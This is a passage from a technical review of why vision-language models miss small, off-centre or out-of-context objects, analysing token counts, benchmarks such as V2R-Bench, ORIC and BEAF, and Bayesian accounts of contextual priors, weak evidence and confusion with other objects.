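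A better prompt might have reduced the problem. For most of their other tasks, Liu and colleagues told the VLM to ignore the position of the robot arm, but the faucet prompts don't include this instruction. They dealt with the problem by choosing which image to show the VLM. A separate encoder compares each frame of an attempt with pictures of a success, and the VLM judges only the most similar frame. On three tasks, this gave more accurate judgements than always using the last frame, and took fewer calls to the VLM.

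However, if no frame reaches a similarity of 0.95, the system gives no reward for success and does not query the VLM. A robot that turned the faucet correctly with its arm in an unusual pose could therefore count as having failed. A robot searching for a chair could likewise move until its view resembled the reference image, but it would need to keep looking when the similarity was low rather than conclude that the chair was gone.

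## Small, off-centre and inconspicuous objects

A camera that backs away from a chair still shows the same side of it, but the chair takes up less of the picture and becomes less prominent. Besides size, prominence depends on the target's position in the frame and on its contrast, which is how much its brightness and colour differ from its surroundings. Object salience expresses size as a share of the image:

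salience = pixels covered by the object / pixels in the whole image

Salience is a property of the photograph, but the information a model receives also depends on how it resizes the photograph and how many visual tokens it uses to represent it.

### A mug in pixels and in tokens

Suppose a mug fills a square of 40×40 pixels in a photograph of 1,000×1,000 pixels. Its salience is 1,600 / 1,000,000, or 0.16%. LLaVA-1.5 uses patches of 14×14 pixels, so at the original size the mug would be 2.9 patches wide and cover the area of about eight. But LLaVA-1.5 works on images of 336×336 pixels, according to *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024). After the photograph shrinks to that size, the mug is 13.4 pixels wide, slightly less than one patch. Unless it fits within a single patch, it is spread across two or four patches that also contain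 background.

Qwen3-VL keeps a photograph of this size almost unchanged. The mug covers about six of the model's 16-pixel patches, or about 1.5 visual tokens.

Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, express this as the number of tokens that an object spans per side:

S = m × s / t

Here m is the object's width in the original image, s is the factor by which the image shrinks, and t is the width of a token in pixels. For the mug, S is 40 × 0.336 / 14, or 0.96, in LLaVA-1.5 and about 1.24 in Qwen3-VL, although the mug's salience is the same in both cases.

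Making an object less salient does little harm if the model still represents it with as many tokens. Schild and de Melo (2026), in *Can't Find Waldo*, placed images on larger white canvases, which makes everything in them less salient without altering the images themselves. Accuracy fell by at most 10%, and it barely changed for models that process images at their original resolution. Adding white space in only one direction reduced accuracy more (by 5–18%), even though it produced fewer tokens, probably because the models were trained on few images with such extreme proportions. Real surroundings could be more harmful than a white margin because they can contain things that the model confuses with the target.

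Shrinking an image also lowers the contrast of fine details. If the mug's handle is two pixels wide and 90 brightness levels darker than the wall, reducing the image to a third of its width averages the handle with a one-pixel strip of wall, and the difference in brightness drops to about 60 levels.

### V2R-Bench

The most detailed test of size and position on older models is V2R-Bench, which Fan and colleagues published in April 2025. Its 428,000 images show objects in different positions, in eight directions, against plain colours and realistic scenes, and at object-to-background ratios from 1/2 to 1/20. The model has to identify the object in one task and the direction of an arrow in another. Fan and colleagues also applied these variations to images from existing benchmarks.

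They tested 21 models. The table gives the share of objects that five of them named correctly under each variation.

| Model | Position | Rotation | Scale | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.5% | 29.8% | 31.9% | 26.7% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 26.0% | 26.2% | 27.8% | 26.2% |
| GLM-4V-9B | 14.1% | 9.3% | 38.1% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 5.9% | 6.7% | 17.5% | 6.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 5.6% | 6.4% | 17.4% | 6.4% |

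GPT-4o was the strongest model overall, although GLM-4V-9B beat it on scale. With arrows, GPT-4o was right 69.5% to 79.9% of the time.

The low scores for naming objects are hard to interpret. Fan and colleagues describe the task as having 90 classes, but their appendix lists only ten kinds of object: eight animals, a car and a plane. The published prompt is an instruction to identify the object and doesn't list the classes, so some answers marked wrong may be correct names for the object. They also give no separate score for large, upright, centred objects, which would show how much of the difficulty comes from the variations.

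Fan and colleagues studied the effect of size most closely in LLaVA. Its accuracy fell sharply as the object shrank to 1/100 of the image (a tenth of the width and height), then levelled off. They compare this to the limit of human visual acuity, but accuracy may have levelled off because it was already too low to fall much further. In LLaVA-1.5, an object of that size spans 2.4 patches per side. A model that represents the same image with more tokens would have more of them for the object, so there is no reason to expect the same threshold in every model.

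The models were also more accurate when the target was away from the centre. For objects, the advantage was small, between 0.01 and 2.86 percentage points across seven models. For arrows, it was between 0.98 and 8.69 points. LLaVA-1.5 scored below 2% on objects both at the centre and away from it, yet its overall score on the position test was 5.6%. These scores presumably come from different sets of images, which is another reason not to rely on such small differences.

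### Encoder, projector and language model

To find the source of the errors, Fan and colleagues examined each part of the models separately. When an object's scale or context changed, the encoder's classification of the image shifted in the same direction as the VLM's answer. They concluded that the VLM's weakness comes partly from its encoder.

They then trained linear probes on the vectors before and after the projector. For LLaVA-1.5, probe accuracy fell from 44.2% to 3.2% on objects and from 82.6% to 11.7% on arrow directions. Fan and colleagues call this an irrecoverable loss of information and consider the projector the main bottleneck. When they translated the projector's output into the nearest words in the language model's vocabulary, only some of the words related to the image, and these changed when the object's size or surroundings did.

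But some of the information must survive the projector, because the language model receives the image only through it, and LLaVA-1.5 still named 39.9% of the arrow directions correctly in the position test. The probe's 11.7% is slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight directions. The probe must therefore have missed information that the language model could use, perhaps because a simple linear classifier could not read it. This is consistent with the results of Chandhok and colleagues' probes, which found little loss at the same model's projector, although they used large, central objects.

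To test the language model separately, Fan and colleagues replaced the image with a grid of text containing a word such as "dog". All six language models found the word at least 85% of the time when asterisks filled the rest of the grid. When random words filled it instead, the scores ranged from 42% to 98%. None gave the word's coordinates correctly more than 6% of the time. Language models can therefore have trouble with position even without an encoder or projector.

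### Is the weakness architectural?

Fan and colleagues conclude from two training experiments that the weakness lies in how VLMs are built rather than in their training data. In the first, they trained a model on part of the benchmark and tested it on the rest. In the second, they added visual variations to a general set of training images and questions.

The more varied training data helped only slightly. Training directly on spatial tasks made the model better at those tasks, but no more robust when an object moved or turned. It learned to report the coordinates of a point, for example, but still failed to trace a path through several points.

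In these experiments, a modest amount of extra training did not solve the problem, but a larger amount might. Fan and colleagues suggest that they had too little data to cover all the variations. They also did not train two different architectures on the same data, which would directly test their conclusion.

Some of Fan and colleagues' own results suggest that training matters. Qwen2-VL has an encoder, a projector and a language model like the others, but the probes became more accurate after its projector, with accuracy on objects rising from 44.6% to 65.9%. Fan and colleagues attribute this to training the encoder together with the language model. Zhang and colleagues had found a similar exception in 2024. Most of the models they tested read numbers less accurately as the digits became smaller, even when they stayed equally sharp. Qwen-VL-Chat, which had been trained on 25 million text-reading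 examples, read small digits as well as large ones.

More recent models provide stronger evidence. Shi and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 and Gemini 4 convert an image into the same number of tokens, about 1,090. Yet to reach 90% recall and precision on their controlled images, Gemini 3.8 needed targets 0.76 tokens wide, while Gemini 4 needed only 0.29. The newer model can therefore work with targets about a seventh of the area. Better training or changes inside the model could explain this, but the number of tokens clearly doesn't determine how small an object a model can recognise.

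One limit does come from the design. If a model accepts at most N tokens per image, the number of tokens that a target spans per side in an image of W×H pixels is at most

S = m × √(N / (W × H))

Doubling the number of tokens raises this limit by only 41%. However good the model is, a large enough image will make the mug too small for it to recognise.

### Centre and edge in newer tests

Later studies don't confirm a general advantage for objects near the edge. In *Beyond the Vision Encoder*, Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2025) arranged nine pictures in a 3×3 grid and asked models whether any matched a caption. One picture always matched, so every "no" was a false denial. The researchers moved the matching picture through all nine positions, and the table shows how the rate of false denials depended on its position.

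| Model | False denials, centre | Lowest rate in any position | Highest rate in any position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 8.4% | 8.4% | 13.3% |
| InternVL3-8B | 18.2% | 13.0% | 18.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 34.1% | 22.3% | 34.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.3% | 15.9% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.2% | 23.8% | 32.0% |

The centre was the best position for Gemma-3n and the worst for InternVL3 and LLaVA-1.6. Results from other tests are also mixed. Schild and de Melo found that models did better when an image was in the centre of a white canvas than when it was in the top left corner. *CIVET* (2025) moved a single object through a 9×9 grid and found higher accuracy near the centre for some models and questions, but no clear pattern for others.

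Researchers also disagree about the cause. Zhu and colleagues found that the match between a picture's visual features and its caption hardly changed with position, so they attribute the effect to the language model, in which each visual token can draw only on earlier ones. But Fan and colleagues found position effects in the encoder as well.

*Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how an encoder can lose information about an object it has detected. The researchers tested CLIP and related encoders on photographs of two objects and asked which description fitted best. One encoder, SigLIP, was right in 97.1% of cases when the smaller object was near the centre and 69.6% when it was to one side or underneath. The gap remained in artificial images that kept the object's size constant. The vectors for individual patches still contained information about off-centre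 objects, but much of it was lost when the encoder combined these vectors into one for the whole image.

Most VLMs use the patch vectors, so they do not necessarily inherit this bias. A system that relies on the vector for the whole image could miss a mug at the edge of the frame even if its encoder had detected it. MyVLM's concept heads rely on such a vector.

Small shifts in position can matter too. Zhang and colleagues moved numbers a few pixels at a time and found that several models read a number better when a vertical patch boundary cut through it. This may be because the number then occupied more patches.

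### Small details in large photographs

Several benchmarks test whether models can find small details in large photographs. The questions in V*Bench cover the attributes and relative positions of small objects, in images that average 2,246×1,583 pixels according to *BVS* (2026). The images in HR-Bench 8K average 7,431×5,358 pixels. The 4K version crops these images around the target objects, which makes the targets more prominent, according to *Self-Prophetic Decoding to Unlock Visual Search in LVLMs* (2026). VisualProbe combines small targets with many distractors in 4K images (*Towards High-Resolution Visual Perception via Hierarchical Entity Exploration*, 2026).

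In *Know When to Zoom* (November 2026), Vohra and Xu tested seven recent models on 601 multiple-choice questions from V*Bench, HR-Bench 8K and MME-RealWorld, which includes satellite and surveillance images. They added an answer option saying that the image did not show enough detail, and counted it as wrong. They also gave the models an eye test with short printed codes, measuring how tall the letters had to be for a model to read half the codes correctly. All results in the table are for default settings.

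| Model | Readable letter height, image 1,024 pixels wide | Readable letter height, image 8,000 pixels wide | Correct answers about small objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.2 pixels | 12.0 pixels | 72.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 pixels | 15.1 pixels | 71.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.2 pixels | 13.2 pixels | 68.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.7 pixels | 14.4 pixels | 59.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.8 pixels | 13.7 pixels | 58.6% |
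| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.3 pixels | Image rejected | 50.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4–6 pixels | Image rejected | 38.6% |

Letters have to be larger in the large image mainly because the services shrink it. Claude, for example, reduces an 8,000×6,000-pixel photograph to less than a third of its width, so a car 20 pixels wide ends up about six pixels wide. OpenAI's default setting rejects very large images instead, and Vohra and Xu marked all 215 questions about rejected photographs as wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 79.0% on the accepted photographs.

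The readable sizes are close to a best case, because the codes were black on white and a red ring marked their position. A grey mug against a grey wall would probably have to be larger to be recognised. V2R-Bench does not vary contrast either, so there is much less evidence about contrast than about size and position.

Shrinking the photographs does not explain all the errors. On the 304 questions where Claude received the photograph at full size, cutting it into tiles still raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points for Haiku 5.5 and 5.3 for Sonnet 5.5.

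### Too few pixels or too few tokens

A small object may be hard to recognise because the image contains too little detail or because the model represents that detail with too few tokens. In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They reduced the images to about a seventeenth of their original pixels, then selected the questions that a model got wrong with the reduced image alone but right when it also received a sharp crop of the target.

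Next, they replaced the sharp crop with an enlarged piece of the reduced image, which adds tokens but no detail. On V*Bench, this corrected 69% to 73% of the errors, whereas enlarging a random region of the same size corrected at most 7%. Most of the targets were therefore still recognisable in the reduced image but occupied too few tokens. The models benefited from enlarging target objects to between six and twelve times their width in the reduced image. Text needed less enlargement but more often required the original pixels.

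At full resolution, the two Qwen models in the study answered 79% to 84% of the V*Bench questions correctly, compared with 91% to 95% for all three models when they also received the crop. The higher scores depend on knowing where the target is. When the models had to locate it themselves in the most reduced images, their boxes covered it for 19% to 62% of the questions.

### Searching with a reference image

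Most questions in V*Bench and HR-Bench are about an object's properties, not whether it is present. Shi and colleagues' tests are closer to searching for a target. Each model receives a reference image of a symbol and a large drawing, and must mark every copy of the symbol in the drawing. The table gives the results for whole drawings.

| Model | Architectural drawings, recall | Architectural drawings, precision | Combined floor plans, recall | Combined floor plans, precision |
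|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 4 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.28 |

Even the best model missed more than a third of the symbols on the combined floor plans. Misses were generally more common than false marks, but false marks were not rare, so small targets don't simply make models mark fewer symbols. Some of the false marks may have been on the right symbol but too far from its centre to count as correct. The results also depend on the number of objects in a drawing, not only their size.

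The copies of a symbol are interchangeable, so the task does not require a model to recognise one particular object. Recognising a particular object, such as a mug with a chip in its rim, would take more detail.

Models also differ in how they answer when they can't make out a detail. Vohra and Xu looked at questions that a model answered correctly with tiles but not with the whole photograph. Claude and Gemini both chose "not enough detail" in about half of these cases. In the other half, Claude usually gave a wrong answer with low confidence, while Gemini was always confident. Confident wrong answers made up 5% to 9% of these cases overall for the Claude models and 43% to 48% for the Gemini models. Yet when the printed codes were too small to read, all seven models usually answered that they couldn't read them. Vohra and Xu suggest that multiple-choice questions encourage guessing because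 they always offer a plausible answer. A yes/no question about whether a mug is in the room also offers a plausible answer.

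## Clutter and unexpected surroundings

The other objects in a picture can cause errors in two ways. They can compete with the target, so that the model misses a chair among desks, coats and boxes. They can also create an expectation about what the picture contains. Offices usually contain computer mice and not trains, so a model is likely to miss a train that stands in an office, and to report a mouse beside a keyboard when there is none. Unlike competition, expectation can cause errors even in an uncluttered picture, such as one of a single keyboard on an empty desk.

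Bayes' rule shows how an expectation can outweigh what is visible:

odds that the object is present = odds from the scene × strength of the visual evidence

Suppose one office in 10,000 contains a train, and some blurred pixels are 1,000 times as likely to appear if a train is there. The odds of a train are then about 1 to 10, so the best guess is still that there isn't one. Now suppose nine in ten desks with a keyboard also have a mouse, and a dim patch of desk is five times as likely to look bare if the mouse is missing. If the patch looks bare, the odds are still 1.8 to 1 in favour of a mouse, so the best guess is that there is one, even when the mouse is missing.

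Guesses of this kind are mostly right in ordinary photographs. Relying on the scene becomes a fault when the object is plainly visible, or plainly missing, and the model still guesses from the scene.

### Naming five objects at once

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision Language Models*, studied competition by changing how many objects a model had to name at once. Their test, ROPE, marks objects in a photograph with red boxes and offers 50 possible names. The model names five objects, either all in one answer or one at a time in response to five separate questions. The table shows how often five models chose the right name in photographs from outside the source datasets' training sets.

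| Model | Random objects, together | Random objects, separately | Five different kinds, together | Five different kinds, separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 30.6% | 34.9% | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 27.6% | 42.7% | 8.4% | 23.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 29.3% | 51.7% | 17.7% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4V | 45.5% | 47.3% | 34.2% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4o | 63.3% | 63.5% | 54.5% | 53.7% |

For random objects, larger LLaVA models were better at naming one object at a time but no better at naming five together. GPT-4o did equally well both ways, so even in 2024 not every model was worse at naming objects together.

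Earlier answers in the model's text also interfered with later ones. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues gave LLaVA the correct names of four objects of one kind and asked it to name a fifth object of another kind. It nearly always repeated the earlier name, and its accuracy on the fifth object fell almost to zero, compared with 23.4% when it was asked about the same objects alone. When all five objects were of the same kind, it scored over 90% with the earlier answers supplied, but much of that success evidently came from repetition.

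ROPE varies the number of objects the model must name, not the amount of clutter in the photograph. Chen and colleagues found that LLaVA-13B made more mistakes in photographs with more kinds of objects, but such photographs may also be harder in other ways. ROPE marks only objects that are present, so the mistakes are wrong names, not false denials. APPCON-BENCH added a distractor, which lowered the scores of people and the best model by similar amounts, but its images show single objects on a plain surface.

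### Searching several images

Competition can also come from other images, as when a robot has eight photographs of a building and only one shows the chair. *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (Min, Kim and colleagues, CVPR 2026) tested 29 models on questions about sets of images. The benchmark, MIOH, has 3,484 questions in four tasks: identifying whether an object is present, counting objects, checking whether an object has a certain attribute, and determining where it is in relation to something else. Some questions are about the whole set ("Is there at least one surfboard in any of these images?"). Others require the model to compare two images or pick the one that fits a description.

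MIOH makes the questions harder by adding images, by choosing targets that are small, partly hidden or otherwise hard to recognise, or by asking about absent objects that would be expected in the scene, such as a frying pan in a kitchen. The table gives accuracy on the questions about whether an object is present.

| Model | Easy | Hard-to-see target | Expected but absent target | More images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
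| GPT-5 | 91.4% | 78.4% | 88.6% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.0% | 80.7% | 81.5% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 87.3% | 76.4% | 75.5% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.0% | 73.6% | 76.0% | 28.0% |
| Average of all models | 62.4% | 51.5% | 51.9% | 30.0% |

Adding images hurt performance by far the most. Some loss is unavoidable because there are more chances to make a mistake. If a model is right about each image 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it is right about all eight images in a set only 66% of the time (0.95⁸). To test whether this explained the whole loss, Min and colleagues also asked about each image separately and combined the answers. Mistakes add up in that procedure too, yet every model they compared did better with it than when given all the images at once.

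Min and colleagues conclude that models have trouble keeping track of objects across images, which would also be consistent with the confusion between views in MVH-Bench. But a model might also use fewer visual tokens per image when it receives many images, and so lose detail before combining them. When the task is to identify which image contains the target, adding images can also make a lucky guess less likely.

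GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored less than three percentage points lower on misleading scenes than on easy ones. This comparison is approximate because the easy and hard sets contain different questions. InternVL3.5-8B, for example, scored higher on questions about expected but absent objects (55.5%) than on the easy questions (34.0%). Over all four tasks, the two leading models, both from 2025, scored 64.4% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 63.1% (GPT-5), while the average model scored 36.1%.

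### Objects that do not fit the scene

*ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) shows a picture of an office in which GPT-5 recognised a computer mouse but answered that there was no train, although one was prominent. For a picture of a baseball field, GPT-5 correctly answered that there was no car but wrongly answered that there was a sports ball.

The researchers first tested the idea on 50 questions from POPE, keeping each image and its correct answer but changing the object asked about. For an image of a baseball field, they replaced a question about a baseball bat with one about a vehicle that was also in the picture. For an image of a cow in a field, they replaced a question about an absent truck with one about an absent sheep. The F1 scores of four models, averaged over yes and no answers, fell from between 96 and 100 to about 58–61. However, the researchers chose the new objects by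 hand and may have picked unusually difficult ones.

The full benchmark automates the choice of objects. For questions whose answer is yes, the method splits the labelled objects in a COCO photograph into a larger and a smaller half by area. GPT-5 receives only the names of the larger objects and classifies each smaller object as likely or unlikely to be there. The unlikely objects become candidates for questions. In a kitchen, the method might pass over a spoon and keep a teddy bear.

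For questions whose answer is no, the method finds the photograph in the collection most similar to the original. CLIP then scores how well that similar photograph matches the phrase "an image contains" followed by the name of each object missing from the original. The questions are about the objects with the highest scores. The result is 1,000 questions about unexpected objects that are present and 1,000 about expected objects that are absent.

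To measure the effect of these choices, Li, Ling and colleagues replaced one type of question at a time with questions about random objects. The error rates were:

| Model | False denials, random objects | False denials, unexpected objects | False affirmations, random objects | False affirmations, expected objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18.5% | 28.1% | 3.9% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17.1% | 25.7% | 2.9% | 16.1% |
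| InternVL3-9B | 19.1% | 31.2% | 2.2% | 18.3% |
| Emu3-Chat | 32.8% | 51.3% | 2.7% | 18.8% |

Both errors became more common. False affirmations increased at least fourfold, from a low level, while false denials increased by about half.

Object size could partly explain the increase in false denials, since the method takes unexpected objects only from the smaller half. Small objects make up 44.8% of the present objects in ORIC-Bench and 27.6% of those in POPE. But the difference remains among objects of similar size. GPT-5 confirmed 94.3% of large objects in POPE and 84.3% in ORIC-Bench, compared with 78.2% and 67.9% of small ones. Wrong labels don't seem to explain much of the increase either. In a manual check of 300 questions, the researchers found only six that were mislabelled or did not have the intended mismatch, although they rated another 125 as borderline.

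How the expectation shows up depends on whether a model tends to answer yes or no. On the full benchmark, GPT-5 denied 29.1% of the present objects and affirmed 13.4% of the absent ones. (The published recall for absent objects implies 11.4%, but that recall does not fit GPT-5's other scores and is probably a misprint.) LLaVA-1.6-13B showed the opposite pattern, denying 18.5% of the present objects and affirming 32.4% of the absent ones. GLM-4V-9B denied 61.8% of the present objects and affirmed 8.4% of the absent ones.

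Li, Ling and colleagues also sorted the errors that persisted across four wordings of the question. For all three models they examined, about half the errors involved an expectation from the whole scene, and the rest involved a usual companion or a missing member of a set. They conclude that whole scenes are the hardest case. But in their manual check, about half of the questions were also of this type, so the errors may reflect the mix of questions rather than greater difficulty.

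### Training on unexpected scenes

The same researchers then trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 questions of this kind, made from other COCO photographs. They used reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model learns from scores for its own answers. It writes eight responses to each question, each with some reasoning and a final yes or no. A response earns one point for the right answer and one for the required format, and the method compares it with the other seven:

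adjusted score = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If six responses earn two points and two earn one, the mean is 1.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answers get an adjusted score of about +0.58 and the wrong ones about −1.73. Training makes responses with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If all eight earn the same number of points, the model learns nothing from that question.

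The average F1 rose from 79.55 to 82.79. About four fifths of the reduction in errors came from absent objects, where false affirmations fell from 15.3% to 10.2%. False denials fell only from 25.5% to 24.1%, so the trained model still missed about a quarter of the unexpected objects. Asking the untrained model to reason step by step lowered its F1 slightly, to 78.46.

The training questions ask only about objects that fit the scene but are absent, or that do not fit but are present, so a model could score well by answering the opposite of what the scene suggests. The reward depends only on the final answer and the format, so it would not penalise this shortcut. Results on other tests give some reassurance. F1 rose from 87.5 to 90.5 on questions from AMBER, a more general hallucination test, and stayed almost the same on HallusionBench, which uses figures and visual illusions. However, each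 test had only 200 questions, so the improvement on AMBER amounts to about six answers.

### Swapping one object for another

ORIC changes only the question, whereas *Causal-HalBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes the picture. In its example, a person is skiing along a snowy trail, and an image generator replaces the person with a bear. Gemini chose each replacement from objects that rarely appear with a selected object in the original, in this case the skis. After discarding poor edits by hand, the researchers had 1,387 edited versions of 757 COCO photographs.

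They ask three kinds of question: about a context object that is still there (the skis), about the inserted object (the bear), and about an absent object that often accompanies the removed one (a snowboard). If models associate skis and snowboards with people, replacing the person should make them less likely to affirm either. The three measures are:

CAC = accuracy on the skis before the swap − accuracy after it

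AAC = accuracy on the snowboard after the swap − accuracy before it

CHR = share of inserted objects, such as the bear, that the model denies

CAC is the change in accuracy on contextual objects, and AAC is the change in accuracy on absent objects. CHR stands for "counterfactual object hallucination rate", although it counts false denials. The table shows five of the nine models. Its last column, calculated from the published accuracies, gives the share of contextual objects that each model denied in the original photographs.

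| Model | CAC | AAC | CHR | Context objects denied before the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 1.5 | 12.4% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.1 | 0.3 | 21.4% | 18.1% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 5.4 | 10.2 | 7.4% | 9.0% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 2.8 | 7.1 | 29.3% | 11.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.8 | 0.5 | 27.3% | 30.0% |

Xu and colleagues describe most of the CAC values as high, but the largest is 8.1 percentage points. AAC is below three points for seven of the nine models. Replacing one companion does not remove the expectation, because the snow and the trail are still there.

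CHR is harder to interpret because it has no baseline. A model may deny that the bear is present because it is unexpected in the scene, or because the model often misses objects. Six of the nine models denied the out-of-place objects less often than ordinary context objects in the original photographs. The inserted objects may have been larger or more central, so expectation may still have had an effect. But a high CHR alone is not evidence of that effect, except perhaps for InternVL2.5-8B, which denied the inserted objects more than twice as often as the ordinary ones.

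The edits may also cause errors. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the generator can blend an object badly into the background or damage the objects around it, and a damaged pair of skis would raise CAC without any change in expectation. They used CLIP to confirm that the edited region looked more like the new object than the old one, but that check doesn't show that the skis were intact.

### Removing an object and asking again

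A model may correctly answer that an object is present by relying on the rest of the scene instead of detecting the object, and its answer for the original photograph alone cannot show which it did. *BEAF* (Moon, Nam and colleagues, 2024) tests for this by erasing the object and repeating the question. If a model answers that there is an apple on the table because tables often have apples, it will probably give the same answer after the apple is erased.

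Moon and colleagues made 1,727 edited versions of POPE's 500 photographs. For each version, software erased all objects of one kind and filled in the background. People then removed leftover shadows and fragments, since a remaining tail, for example, would show that there had been a cat. The model answers each question about an erased object twice, once for the original photograph and once for the edited one. It can be right both times, be wrong both times, repeat "yes" or repeat "no". Moon and colleagues call being right both times true understanding, which is the same as pair accuracy, and they call repeating either answer stubbornness.

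| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Right both times | "Yes" both times | "No" both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 74.9% | 24.3% | 72.0% | 3.5% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 71.5% | 11.1% | 84.4% | 4.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 79.7% | 32.6% | 61.3% | 6.0% |
| Shikra-7B | 84.5% | 52.7% | 31.2% | 15.7% |

LLaVA-1.5-13B answered about three quarters of all questions correctly, but when objects it had correctly said were present were erased, it still said yes three quarters of the time. The test is harder than POPE because the erased objects were originally part of the scene and so fit it perfectly. Shikra did best, possibly because its training included the locations of objects.

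A model that says yes both with and without the apple may still have detected it in the original picture. The table alone may have been enough reason to say yes. In terms of Bayes' rule, the odds were above 1 in both cases. Whether or not the model detected the apple, its yes provides little information about whether the apple is there. MyVLM made a similar mistake when it reported targets in frames that showed only their usual surroundings.

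A fourth measure, indecision, counts changed answers about objects that were left unaltered. The six models changed between 5.2% and 7.0% of these answers. In one scene, most of Shikra's wrong answers became right when a vase or a book was erased, so those objects may have been misleading the model. Moon and colleagues tested only models from 2023, so their figures don't show how often current models repeat a yes.

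### Removing the background

If surroundings mislead a model, removing them should help. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that removing the background helped considerably, though the task was counting rather than judging whether an object is present. They altered images of familiar things, for example by giving a puma a fifth leg or an Adidas logo a fourth stripe, and asked how many legs or stripes there were. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini counted correctly in every unaltered image. On the altered images, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers gave the usual number. With the background removed, accuracy rose by 21 percentage points, to 38.14%, and answers giving the usual number fell to 35.12%.

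The researchers changed the "background" in different ways for different kinds of image. In the photographs, they cut out the animal or logo from its background. In drawings of flags, game boards and optical illusions, they removed or redrew the surrounding pattern, which was sometimes what made the image familiar. The 21 points therefore combine several changes and cannot be used to predict how much a model would improve at finding a chair in a cluttered room.

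A later study with newer models found a smaller gain. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of normal and altered images. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy on the altered images by 4.3 points. The blur left an animal's legs sharp, and a leg may be enough to identify the animal, so the models could still have expected the usual number. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the expectation came mainly from the picture, not the wording.

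Alzahrani and colleagues also found that missing parts misled models more than extra ones. Models gave the usual number 64–67% of the time when the edit had removed a part, such as one of four legs, and 22–36% of the time when it had added parts. An extra leg is visible in the image, but a model can detect a missing leg, like the missing mouse, only by checking the place where it should be.

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to questions about presence, because one of its five subject areas is whether an object has the parts it normally has. Sun and colleagues report that average accuracy over all five areas fell from 78.3% on original images to 46.7% on altered ones for GPT-5, and from 70.7% to 46.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. Their prompts mention what is normally true before asking the question, so some of the errors may come from relying on the prompt.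 Sun and colleagues also gave the models crops and enlargements of the altered region, which removed most of the surroundings from view. These helped GPT-5 and Claude, but made little difference or lowered accuracy for several open models.

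## Three explanations of the errors

When a model answers that a room has no chair although one is visible, the error could have any of three causes. The model may have assigned a low prior probability to a chair being there, the visual tokens may contain too little information about the chair, or the model may have compared the reference image with another piece of furniture. It matters which explanation is right because a sharper camera would solve only some of these problems.

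### The three arguments

The contextual-prior explanation rests on three premises:

1. The scene or the wording makes one answer likely before the model uses the target's own pixels.
2. Enough visual evidence for the right answer reaches the language model.
3. The expectation still affects the scores for "yes" and "no" more than that evidence does.

The model therefore gives the expected answer, even when the target is plain to see.

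The weak-evidence explanation denies that enough evidence arrives:

1. The target covers few visual tokens, or darkness, blur or the encoder has removed the details that identify it.
2. The language model receives the image only through those tokens.
3. The question demands a yes or a no, even if the tokens favour neither.

Something else then decides the answer, such as a habit of saying no.

In the wrong-object explanation, the evidence is strong but belongs to something else:

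1. The images contain another object, or another view, that shares some of the target's features.
2. Those features reach the language model clearly.
3. The model attaches them to the target.

The model may then report the blue office chair because it detected a different blue chair, or report that the chair is absent because it checked the wrong one.

Bayes' rule shows why a single answer can't distinguish between these explanations. Suppose a picture contains a chair, but the odds of a chair in that kind of scene are 1 to 100. Clear evidence that multiplies the odds by 20 raises them to 1 to 5, so the best guess is still no. If the odds start at 1 to 5 and the picture is too dark to change them, the best guess is also no. The model wrongly denies the chair in both cases, because of a strong expectation in the first and weak evidence in the second. A model that takes its evidence from the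 wrong object may also give the wrong answer, even if its calculation is sound.

The explanations do make different predictions about what happens when an experimenter changes the test.

| Change | Contextual prior | Weak evidence | Wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping the image to a target that is present | Fewer false denials, because the scene is gone | Fewer false denials, if the target gets more visual tokens | Fewer errors, if the crop cuts out the competing object |
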